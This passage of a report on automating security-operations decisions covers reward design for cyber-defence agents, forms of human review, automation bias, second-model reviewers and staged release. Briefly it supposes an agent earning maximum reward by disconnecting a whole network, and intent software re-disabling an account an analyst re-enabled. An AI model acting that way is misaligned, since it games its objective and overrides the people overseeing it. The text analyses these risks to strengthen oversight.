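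The researchers needed a measure that did not depend on any of the rewards, so they counted compromised machines after each side's move. A count taken only at the end of a step would miss a machine that the attacker compromised and the agent immediately cleaned. The table gives the average number of compromised machines in the 50-machine network over 25 training runs for each reward.

| Test | +1 when no machine is compromised | −1 for each compromised machine | −1 only when all are compromised |
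|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker moves first, no decoys | 0.90 | 7.68 | 19.72 |
| Defender moves first, no decoys | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |
| Attacker moves first, decoys | 0.90 | 12.53 | 22.84 |
| Defender moves first, decoys | 1.36 | 8.42 | 24.33 |

The sparse reward for a clean network did best in three of the four tests. The lowest possible average when the attacker moves first is 0.90. When the defender moved first without decoys, the dense reward did better in networks of ten or more machines. In that setup, nearly every step ended with a new successful attack, so the agent could earn the sparse reward only when the attacker happened to do nothing. A sparse reward works only if the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it. The penalty for losing the whole network did worst in every test. Once the agent can prevent total defeat, it rarely receives the penalty and has little to learn from.

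In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, the same researchers (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) later used a corrected version of CAGE 2 to compare its standard reward with a sparse one, which gave a point while no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user section.

| Result | Sparse reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
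| Compromised machines, worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of an operational machine, per exercise | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of a supporting server, per exercise | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per exercise | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues judge the sparse agent's behaviour better aligned with the goals of network security because it mostly confined the attacker to user machines. But compared with the standard agent, it allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the server the factory depends on, and its worst cases were worse. A manager concerned mainly with production might reasonably prefer the standard agent. The sparse agent scores better on the researchers' metric partly because the metric counts every machine equally, so choosing a metric involves the same value judgements as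 choosing a reward.

They recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default, but that advice depends on which actions the agent has. Yawning Titan can also let an agent isolate machines, an action the 2025 tests did not include. If isolated machines counted as clean, an agent that could isolate them could earn the maximum reward by disconnecting the whole network. A SOC that used such a reward would have to define success as a clean network with its essential services running, or prevent the agent from isolating machines en masse.

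### From simulation to a real network

All of these results come from simulators, and a good policy in a simulator may fail on a real network. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, describes an intermediate step, which is an emulated version of CybORG, the software behind CAGE, that runs in Amazon's cloud and can validate trained agents. However, the emulated version's code is not public, and the review found that CybORG's actions do not correspond to those a real defender would take. In CAGE 2, for example, an agent can restore a machine with a single choice.

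Real attackers also don't take turns. Bates and colleagues randomised the order of moves in Yawning Titan, so the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond. Compared with tests in which the attacker always moved first, the number of compromised machines, averaged over all network sizes, rose from 0.90 to 6.91 with the sparse reward for a clean network and from 4.13 to 11.75 with the dense reward. The agents had trained with the same random order, so the increase reflects a harder task. Agents that had not trained with this timing could do even worse.

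A simulator's attackers can be too predictable as well. CAGE 2 tested defenders against two active attackers, each following fixed rules. Kiely and colleagues found that a hierarchical approach was the most effective. In a typical design, one component identified which attacker was present and then handed control to an agent trained against it. A real intruder may behave like neither attacker, but the component would still have to choose one of those agents.

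None of these studies tested an agent on a production network, so they are not evidence that skill in a simulator carries over to one. A SOC also cannot calculate the measure that Bates and colleagues used, because it requires knowing exactly which machines are compromised. Before giving such an agent any authority, a team would need to test it in an emulated copy of the team's own network, with the real tools and delays, against attackers not seen in training.

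### Costs and hard constraints

The simplest way to make an agent take disruption into account is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. If *r* is the security reward and *d* the disruption an action causes, the agent can learn to maximise *r* − λ*d*, where λ is the penalty per unit of disruption. The penalty for restoring a machine in CAGE 2 is an example. The agent will still take a disruptive action whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. For example, if disabling the payroll account on payday earns 100 points for stopping an intruder and incurs a penalty of 50, the agent disables the account.

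Penalising an action does not guarantee that agents will take it less often. The standard CAGE 2 reward penalises restoring a machine and the sparse reward does not, yet Bates and colleagues found that agents trained with the sparse reward restored machines less often. A plausible explanation is that these agents kept the attacker out of more machines and so had less to clean up. Penalties for disruption therefore have some experimental support, but only in simulation, and they did not always have the intended effect.

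A hard constraint removes an action from the agent's choices, however large the reward. For example, a rule could allow only a person to disable the payroll account. The authority policy is a hard constraint, and Canale's version, which limited the alerts a model could close, is the only one among these designs with measured results. He tested alert closure in a simulation but did not test containment actions.

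Constraints may reduce performance only slightly. One CAGE 2 entry with an action mask, which blocks selected choices, scored about the same as an entry that used the same learning algorithm without a mask. The two may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence. Constraints protect only against harms that someone has listed, and the agent still needs a sensible objective for choosing among the permitted actions.

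### Intents that software translates into responses

Huang and colleagues propose giving the software goals, called security intents, instead of fixed steps. A security intent describes a desired condition, such as a server that no longer communicates with an attacker. In their formal version, an intent has four parts: the attack technique, technical details from the alert, the file, connection or other object that the attack uses, and a defensive technique that acts on the same object. The techniques come from ATT&CK and D3FEND, the MITRE Corporation's catalogues of attack and defence methods.

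One agent would choose intents, and another would translate them into commands for whatever tools the organisation has. In the researchers' example, an intruder schedules a job on a server to run a script that keeps contacting the intruder's control server. The system would first block that connection and then delete the malicious files.

They demonstrated these two responses on a single infected pod, the smallest unit of an application in the Kubernetes container system. They did not evaluate performance, and the agent that would learn to choose intents is still a proposal.

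The software infers these intents from alerts, although the name suggests that analysts state them. An intent also cannot record which services must keep running. The balance between security and keeping services running would go into the first agent's reward, a single number that weighs an action's security benefit against the disruption it causes to operations. The team would therefore still have to set the kind of weights that caused trouble in CAGE 2.

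The design favours the least intrusive response that works, so it should end a thief's session rather than disable the payroll account. But it also keeps some intents in force for a set time and corrects any departure from them. If an analyst re-enabled a disabled account, the software might treat her change as a departure and disable the account again. A team that adopts this approach should make an analyst's reversal cancel the intent.

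### Scoring business risk

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, put business disruption directly into the choice of response. In their design, a language model suggests explanations for an alert, a map of the network and its permissions rules out those that are impossible, and a formula ranks the possible responses:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact.

In their example, a finance employee's account requests access to a database server it has never used. Isolating the employee's computer has a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, which gives a score of 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.498, and monitoring scores 0.105.

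Roy and Singh ran this one case in about half a second on an artificial network of 50 nodes. The response was a dry run, and the impact values came from simple rules. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not that the chosen response was the best one. Learning from the results of real actions is still only planned.

The weights need more scrutiny than the speed. If impact runs from 0 to 1, as the example suggests, a response with a containment value of 0.92 and the maximum business impact still scores 0.344, more than three times the score for monitoring. The formula would therefore rank shutting down the production database above monitoring it. The protection comes from Roy and Singh's separate rule of sending high-impact responses to an analyst, not from the score.

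The formula also leaves out the probability that the alert is real. The language model gave its main explanation a confidence of 0.74, but the ranking would have been the same at 0.10. A team could instead rank responses by the expected benefit of acting at once, which is the earlier threshold rule written as an amount of money:

*qD* − (1 − *q*)*W*.

Given the hypothetical company's costs and a 13.8% probability of attack, shutting down the database would lose about $165,500 on average, while isolating a laptop would gain about $260.

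## Dividing decisions between the machine and the analysts

The expected-benefit formula is only as reliable as the company's estimates of *q*, *W* and *D*. When an estimate is wrong, an analyst has to notice the error and correct the machine. She can do this only if the affected cases reach her and she judges them independently.

### Forms of review

Analysts can review the software's actions in other ways besides approving each one beforehand. Under a veto, the software announces an action and goes ahead unless an analyst objects within a time limit. With review afterwards, the software acts at once and an analyst checks every action later. With sampling, an analyst checks only a random share of the actions.

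The table applies each form to the hypothetical company's stricter detector, which flags 116 laptops a day, 100 of them by mistake.

| Form of review | Delay before containment | Reviews a day | Wrong isolations caught | If no analyst responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The wait for an analyst plus the review | 116 | Those she recognises, before any harm | The attack continues |
| Veto within five minutes | Five minutes | 116, each with a deadline | Those she recognises in time | The software acts |
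| Review afterwards | None | 116 | Those she recognises, after some lost work | The laptop stays isolated until the action expires |
| Sampling one in ten | None | About 12 | About a tenth of those she would recognise | Nobody learns the error rate |

If a careful review takes 15 minutes, 116 reviews take 29 hours. Analysts also write reports and attend training. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) assume in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* that analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts, or 6.4 hours of an eight-hour shift. The company would therefore need four or five shifts a day for this one detector, whereas sampling would take three hours.

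A five-minute veto window is too short for a 15-minute review, and a new flag arrives every 12 minutes on average. The analyst can still catch an obvious mistake, such as isolating a laptop during planned maintenance. A veto therefore suits actions she can judge at a glance.

Approval can be just as superficial. *SENTINEL-RL* reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle of detection, investigation, recommendation and human approval. The software is fast, but approval gets only part of that time, which is too short for anyone to examine the evidence for an isolation.

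Ghanem expects sampling to catch more errors than approval when the volume of actions is high, because people who approve a long series of mostly correct actions stop checking. Nobody has tested this hypothesis. If analysts catch 90% of the wrong actions in a 20% sample, they catch 18% of all wrong actions. Sampling then beats approval only if analysts miss more than 82% of the errors when they approve every action, which is a demanding condition. But sampling also has an indirect benefit, because finding one wrong isolation may lead the analyst to a faulty rule that caused fifty others.

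### A model of review capacity

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) calculate how the amount of human review affects a system's results. Three detectors monitor a network, its individual machines and its industrial equipment, and any of them can raise an alert. Together they detect 98.4% of attacks (*P*D) and flag 14.3% of harmless events (*P*F).

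Analysts can review a share *p* of the alerts, chosen at random. They recognise 90% of the attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. The software acts on every alert they do not review. The share of attacks that leads to action, *D*final, and the share of harmless events that does so, *F*final, are then

*D*final = *P*D × [0.9*p* + (1 − *p*)] = 0.984 × (1 − 0.1*p*)

*F*final = *P*F × [0.05*p* + (1 − *p*)] = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95*p*).

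| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review eliminates almost all false alarms, but it also misses some attacks, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of those the detectors found. This usefully corrects the earlier threshold rule, which assumed that the reviewer is always right. The numbers are illustrative, and Aljumaily and colleagues did not check them against a real SOC.

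They conclude that the best share to review lies somewhere in the middle, but their equations do not support this. Both quantities change linearly as *p* rises, so if every missed attack and every false action has a fixed cost, the total cost is linear too. It is therefore lowest with either no review or full review. This remains true if each review also has a fixed cost.

Whether no review or full review is better depends on the relative costs of missed attacks and false actions. In the model, 2% of events are attacks. Moving from no review to full review prevents 0.98 × 0.143 × 0.95 = 0.133 false actions per event but misses 0.02 × 0.984 × 0.1 = 0.00197 more attacks. Ignoring the cost of the reviews, full review is better if a missed attack costs less than about 67.5 times as much as a false action. At the hypothetical company, a missed attack costs $50,000, which is 100 times the cost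 of wrongly isolating a laptop but only a quarter of the cost of wrongly shutting down the database. In the model, no review is therefore better for laptops, and full review is better for the database.

The assumption that software acts successfully on every unreviewed alert also matters. If it succeeds only in a share *s* of cases, the first equation becomes

*D*final = *P*D × [0.9*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*].

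When *s* is below 90%, more review leads to action on more attacks. In a SOC where unreviewed alerts wait in a queue, *s* is zero and every review helps. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and expect a lower *s* to move the optimum towards more review. But the relationship is still linear, so a lower *s* can only change whether minimum or maximum review is better.

### When partial review is best

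Fatigue can produce a middle optimum. Suppose that analysts miss almost no attacks when they review a few alerts, and that their miss rate rises steadily to 10% at full review. The number of lost attacks then grows with *p*², while the number of false actions prevented still grows with *p*. With the laptop costs, and the cost of a false action as the unit, the change in cost per event is

100 × 0.0197 × 0.1*p*² − 0.133*p*,

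which is lowest when *p* is about 0.34. The company should therefore review a third of the alerts, whereas the original model favoured reviewing none.

Choosing which alerts to review by risk has a similar effect. Suppose that 40 of the company's 116 flags rest on weak evidence and include one real attack, while the other 76 include 15. Reviewing the weak group would prevent 37 wrongful isolations, saving about $18,500, but would miss an average of 0.1 attacks, at a cost of $5,000. Reviewing the strong group would prevent 58 wrongful isolations, saving about $29,000, but would miss an average of 1.5 attacks, at a cost of $75,000. The company should therefore review only the weak group.

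The order in which analysts should review alerts depends on what happens to the alerts that nobody reviews. If software acts on them, analysts should start with those where an automated action is most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm. If they wait in a queue, analysts should start with those most likely to be attacks.

Simple signals can help with the second kind of ordering. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five of them on eight alert datasets. True alerts tended to rank higher when alerts were sorted by how many occurred close together, how many different types occurred close together, or how severe the detector rated them. Sorting by how rare or how regular an alert type was did no better than chance. A weighted combination of all five signals did best, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for methods that need more computation,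 such as language models.

Evidence from a product in use is more modest. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes a ranking feature in Microsoft Defender. The feature raised the rate at which analysts opened an incident's alert details by 5.8% compared with ordering by severity (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 6.1%). Opening alert details suggests interest but does not show that analysts found more attacks. The paper's customer survey covered only 17 self-selected organisations.

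A ranking can also fail when attacks change. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) scores rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. On public datasets with a shifted mix of attacks, its method, which accounts for uncertainty in severity and detection, kept a score of 0.996, while the alternatives fell to between 0.004 and 0.82. A team's tests on held-out attack types should therefore include ranking.

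Another way to dismiss fewer real attacks is to require a second analyst's agreement before anyone dismisses a flag. In the model, which ignores delay, having one analyst review each of the 116 flags leaves the company about $35,000 a day worse off than no review. With two analysts who make independent mistakes, dismissed attacks fall from 1.6 a day to 0.16, and the company is about $33,000 a day better off than with no review. The gain shrinks if the second analyst reads the first one's conclusion and adopts it.

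### Training a model to hand cases over

A team can also train a model to choose which cases to hand over, which researchers call learning to defer. Unlike abstention on unfamiliar inputs, learned deferral also considers whether the analyst is likely to do better. For a case *x*, let *L*M(*x*) be the expected loss if the machine decides, *L*H(*x*) the expected loss if the analyst decides, and *c* the cost of her time. The machine should hand over the case when

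*L*M(*x*) > *L*H(*x*) + *c*.

Jalalvand and colleagues applied this idea to alerts. Four classifiers together give each alert one of five priorities, from normal to critical. A reinforcement-learning agent then accepts the priority or passes the alert to an analyst, and learns from the analyst's answer. The system also stores the analyst's answers and applies them to later alerts with the same features.

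The simulation covered 12 weeks of work on each of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst. The analyst had 48 minutes an hour for alerts and needed from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one, so she could check at most 48 alerts an hour, or ten if all were critical.

On UNSW-NB15, the system's precision on critical alerts (the share of alerts it called critical that really were) was 13–16% higher than that of the comparison methods, and it passed 37% fewer alerts to the analyst. On CICIDS2017, precision was 60–67% higher. The number of critical alerts given a lower priority is a better measure of danger, and it fell by 100% on CICIDS2017.

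The simulated analyst always gave the answer recorded in the dataset, so it never made a mistake or grew tired, and *L*H(*x*) in the formula was always zero. The results are therefore evidence that the agent can learn where the classifiers go wrong, but not that it would divide work well with a real person. A real analyst's mistake could also spread, because the system would repeat her stored answer on every matching alert. CICIDS2017 also has serious labelling faults, which the simulated analyst would have accepted as correct.

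Other designs address parts of this problem. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) distributes fraud alerts among several experts without exceeding what they can handle. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) propose a framework that also covers cases the human expert cannot resolve. Because an attacker can overload operators with decoy alerts, *RADAMS* (2021) models their limited attention and uses that model to choose which alerts to show them. A SOC that wants to use learned deferral should first measure its own analysts' error rates by type of alert, because otherwise the system will learn when to defer from error rates that don't match theirs.

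### Alert fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of alert fatigue: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts left undecided, and the drop in analysts' accuracy between the start of a shift and a later time. Severe fatigue often involves all three. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on a tool's score, which gives attackers ways to avoid detection. The evidence that accuracy drops comes largely from analysts' own reports, so a SOC should measure the decline before basing a staffing plan on it.

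Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. In a SOC, an analyst who approves a wrongful lockout makes an error of commission, while one who ignores a suspicious login because its score is low makes an error of omission.

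Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated a percentage from an image and could revise it after seeing an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the system's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent.

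Experts may resist wrong advice better than other people do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, the cadets' odds of following it were about 61% lower, after adjustment for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The groups could still differ in other ways, so training may not be the reason.

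*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers similar evidence. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used paid online participants with no stake in the result. However, Ghanem cites research that found complacency in both experts and novices, and that found training did little to remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A SOC therefore cannot assume that a rate measured in another profession applies to its own analysts.

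There is less evidence on loss of skill. If software handles the routine cases, analysts see only the rare and difficult ones and may be out of practice when they do. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people with fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Neither result concerns analysts over several years, but both suggest that analysts' confidence is a poor test of their skill.

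### How analysts use language models

The most detailed field study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% asked what a command did or how to write one, 22% asked for help with a text, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Three-quarters of the longer exchanges had only two or three questions.

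Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, an announcement from the Australian research agency behind the work, adds that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. But the set-up encouraged this division, because the model had no access to the SOC's systems and analysts could not give it confidential data. Analysts may rely more on an agent that investigates alerts and proposes a lockout.

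Use was also very uneven. One analyst asked about 600 of the questions, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. All of them were volunteers. The researchers did not assess the quality of the model's answers, so they could not measure how often analysts noticed a wrong one. CSIRO plans a follow-up using two years of data and the analysts' own accounts.

Later work has moved closer to agents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked as analysts in a SOC while they built an agent-based assistant and observed how colleagues used it. It also summarises an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered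 Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports a six-month project in which student researchers developed tools with a SOC's analysts.

Relying too much on the machine was a central concern for practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 people in a range of SOC roles. Interviews can show that the concern is common, but not how often over-reliance causes a missed attack. To measure that, researchers would have to give analysts some wrong recommendations and count how many they corrected.

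### Explanations that help analysts disagree

An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance but reduced it when checking the machine's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

Suppose the software proposes disabling the accounts clerk's account. An explanation such as "Unusual behaviour, 93% confidence" gives the analyst nothing to check. Nor does a fluent paragraph about the typical habits of email thieves, though it may sound more persuasive. She can check a statement that someone created a forwarding rule at 03:14 if it comes with a link to the mailbox record. The link should lead to the original record, not to the model's summary.

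Analysts need to know how high a confidence figure must be to justify action. At the hypothetical company, a 14% chance of an attack is enough to justify isolating a laptop, but an analyst who sees only the figure may ignore the alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) simulated this kind of problem on UNSW-NB15 with two types of classifier. Confidence displays that did not match the decision caused more missed attacks, while calibrated displays based on the consequences of errors greatly reduced the simulated losses. No analysts took part, so the result supports the design but does not show that people would use it correctly.

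Analysts can also give their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* and Ghanem both cite research in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but Singh and colleagues note that people may then reject good advice. Because the technique takes time, it suits a decision about the production database better than one about a single email.

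The interface should first show the evidence without a verdict. The analyst records "attack", "harmless" or "unsure", and only then sees the machine's recommendation. If she changes her mind, she notes which piece of evidence persuaded her. The SOC can then measure how often the recommendation changes her answer and how often the change improves her answer.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model could review every decision in seconds, and it would not get tired. The difficulty is that it may miss the same cases as the first. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, measures this:

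ρ = share of cases that escape both models / (first model's error rate × second model's miss rate on independently planted errors).

If ρ is 1, the models fail independently. Suppose the first model wrongly closes 10% of attack alerts, and the second misses 20% of wrong closures that testers planted. If the models failed independently, 2% of attack alerts would escape both. If the second model misses 60% of the first one's own mistakes, 6% escape, three times as many, so ρ is 3.

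The evidence Ghanem collects suggests that values above 1 are common, although it comes mostly from software development. In one study, 48 programs written by AI coding agents to the same specification often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. In another, with 12 models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A third found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Nobody has yet tested Ghanem's main hypothesis, that models that build, defend and test the same system share their faults.

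Ghanem takes seriously the objection that people share faults too, since they have similar training and programs written by separate human teams also fail together. He replies that the relevant comparison is between the reviewer and the machine. A person learned differently from the model and is likely to make different mistakes, but an analyst who reads the model's verdict first may lose that advantage. A team should therefore measure ρ for human reviewers as well.

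The same research gives some support for using varied models. In the study of 48 programs, taking a majority vote among three of them reduced the average number of failures by about two-thirds. But buying the second model from a different company does not guarantee variety, because vendors train on overlapping data and may start from the same base model. *Trusting the Tool* also raises the possibility that a language model will defer to another tool's assurances, so the second model should receive the evidence without the first one's verdict. Like the clean reference model used to detect poisoning, it should be able to keep alerts open but not close them.

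Fixed checks, such as a query to the ticket system, are more independent for the questions they cover, but they cannot decide whether the company should accept the risk of disabling payroll on payday. Ghanem argues that people must still decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the results, and stop it when its internal checks may be compromised. On this view, a second model can replace much of the reviewers' routine checking if its measured ρ is low enough, but it cannot replace the people who set the rules or have the power to stop the system.

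### Measuring whether review works

Ghanem observes that an analyst who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing its decisions. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the chance of 60 correct decisions in a row is less than 5%, so an analyst who approves 60 in a row has probably missed an error.

The override rate alone can mislead. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and analysts override 50. The override rate equals the error rate, but if only 20 of the overrides were correct, analysts caught 40% of the errors and reversed 30 good recommendations. The SOC should report both the share of machine errors that analysts corrected and the share of overrides that were right. It will often have to wait for an investigation to learn which recommendations were wrong.

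Planting errors gives a quicker answer because the team already knows which recommendations are wrong. A colleague inserts a false recommendation into the queue, such as closing an alert copied from a past attack or isolating a healthy laptop. The software must block the action if the analyst approves it. If analysts catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 68% to 99%, so the team should combine results over several months. It should also plant errors sparingly, because frequent ones would make analysts more alert than usual.

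To detect loss of skill, analysts can work through some of the planted cases without the machine. If their unaided catch rate falls while their results with the machine stay the same, they are becoming more dependent on the machine. Ghanem recommends scheduling unaided practice instead of relying on ordinary work to keep analysts competent.

The time analysts spend on each review helps explain these results. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision and tracking the length of the queue. A ten-second approval may be reasonable for a quarantined email, but it is a bad sign for a server that an analyst would need several minutes to investigate. If reviews are short and analysts miss planted errors, the team can reduce the number of cases, add analysts or make the evidence easier to check. If none of this works, the team should stop counting the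 approval as a safeguard and allow the action only if it would trust the software to act alone.

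## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing the machine's authority

A team learns whether it can trust software to act alone by giving it authority in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody. Before it sees any results, the team should write down the evidence it needs for each stage.

| Stage | What the software does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through records of past incidents | Precision above the action's threshold on incidents newer than the training data, and a pass in the tests of data, evasion and new attack types |
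| Shadow mode | Reads live data and records what it would have done, with no power to act | Similar precision over at least a month, and enough cases without a serious mistake |
| Recommendations only | Proposes actions to analysts | Analysts catch most planted errors |
| Limited action | Acts on a small group of machines | Every reversal works, and the measured costs still justify the action |
| Wider authority | Acts on more machines in steps, one type of action at a time | Results stay within the monitoring limits at each step |

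The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies at home and abroad set out a similar order for systems that control physical processes, such as water treatment, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Under this guidance, operators test first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production.

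Replay takes little effort, but a recorded intruder does not react to the defence. Suppose the software would have isolated the accounts clerk's laptop at 03:15, but an analyst actually did so at 09:00. The records from the hours in between show an intruder whom the software would already have cut off, so the team can't use them to judge the software's later decisions. The team also has to feed in each record at the time it reached the SOC, because sorting records by the time of the event leaves out the delays of a live system.

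Shadow mode exposes those delays. Analysts should handle the same alerts without seeing the software's decisions, so that their verdicts stay independent. A month is a sensible minimum for the shadow run because it should include payday, month-end accounting and software updates, which produce unusual but harmless activity, though a month usually includes only one payday.

Once analysts can see the recommendations, their agreement is weak evidence that the software is right, since automation bias could also explain it. The team should measure precision in shadow mode and use the recommendation stage to find out how well analysts check the software's output.

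The small group of machines should resemble the rest of the company. IT staff often volunteer for trials, but they would recognise a wrongful isolation and fix it in minutes, so the trial would underestimate how much work other staff would lose. The team can avoid this by choosing 5% of laptops at random from every department, leaving out protected machines, and using the other 95% as a comparison. It can then measure how much work people lose and how far attacks spread with and without automatic isolation, and use these measurements to replace the estimates of *W* and *D* in the threshold rule.

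### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the software has made *n* decisions and none was wrongful. If the true rate of wrongful actions is θ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A record of 300 trials with no wrongful actions therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1%. With one wrongful action among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

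The team also has to decide which mistakes to count. At the hypothetical company's stricter setting, 100 of the 116 isolations each day hit a healthy laptop. The company accepts those mistakes, but not serious ones, such as isolating the laptop that is running the payroll. If each serious mistake costs $200,000, a 1% rate, which 300 clean trials cannot rule out, would cost an average of $232,000 a day, while automatic isolation gains $30,000. Isolation pays only if the rate stays below about 0.13%, and showing that takes about 2,300 clean trials.

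With 5% of laptops, the company would need 400 days to collect them. Shadow mode would take 20 days because it covers every laptop, and analysts can judge whether an isolation would have been serious without anyone carrying it out. The company has to rely on its protected list and rate caps for mistakes too rare to show up even in shadow mode.

Trials that share a cause provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 300 trials came from ten incidents that each involved 30 laptops for the same reason, they are closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. The count also restarts with each new version of the model, so a team that rents a language model from a provider should stay on one version.

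The bound is valid only if future cases resemble the trials, and an attacker who adapts will make them differ. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake whenever a log entry contains a certain pattern, which occurs in 0.1% of ordinary cases. There is a 74% chance that 300 trials include no such case. If an attacker discovers the pattern and puts it in 5% of later cases, the rate of serious mistakes will be at least 5%, even though the team ran the trials and calculated the bound correctly.

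Extending the shadow period does not test whether people can provoke the defence into wrongful actions, because nobody has a reason to try until it can act. The team therefore needs a red team to attempt this, and should report the results separately from the ordinary error rate.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security vendor whose Falcon sensor detects and blocks attacks on customers' computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early during startup so that it can catch malware that also starts early. A fault in this part can crash the computer.

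CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and AI models. Between versions, the company sends customers small files of detection patterns so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. The faulty update was a pattern file, so the failure was not a model error.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read a value there.

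CrowdStrike released a new version of the file on 19 July at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One new pattern required a particular value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems entered reboot loops. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

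CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern. Its validation program compared the file with the definition, which also specified 21 fields, and not with the inputs the sensor supplied. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The new type also passed a stress test, and several earlier releases worked on customers' machines, but none of this tested the 21st field, however many machines took part. The 3/*n* bound has the same limitation, because a trial without failures is evidence only about the conditions that occurred in it.

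The company then made several changes:

- The tool that builds the sensor now checks the number of fields, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- Automated tests put a specific value, instead of a wildcard, in each field.
- CrowdStrike tests every new set of patterns before release, where it had previously relied on testing the type.
- A new file goes first to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to successively larger groups. The company collects data at each step and withdraws the file if problems appear.
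- Customers can choose when and where they receive these files.

It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

Staged release would have limited the harm, though it would not have removed the fault. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. However, staging makes machines in later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks. How long each step should last depends on how quickly the harm appears. A short wait would catch a crash, which shows up within minutes, but a change that makes software close real alerts may go unnoticed for weeks.

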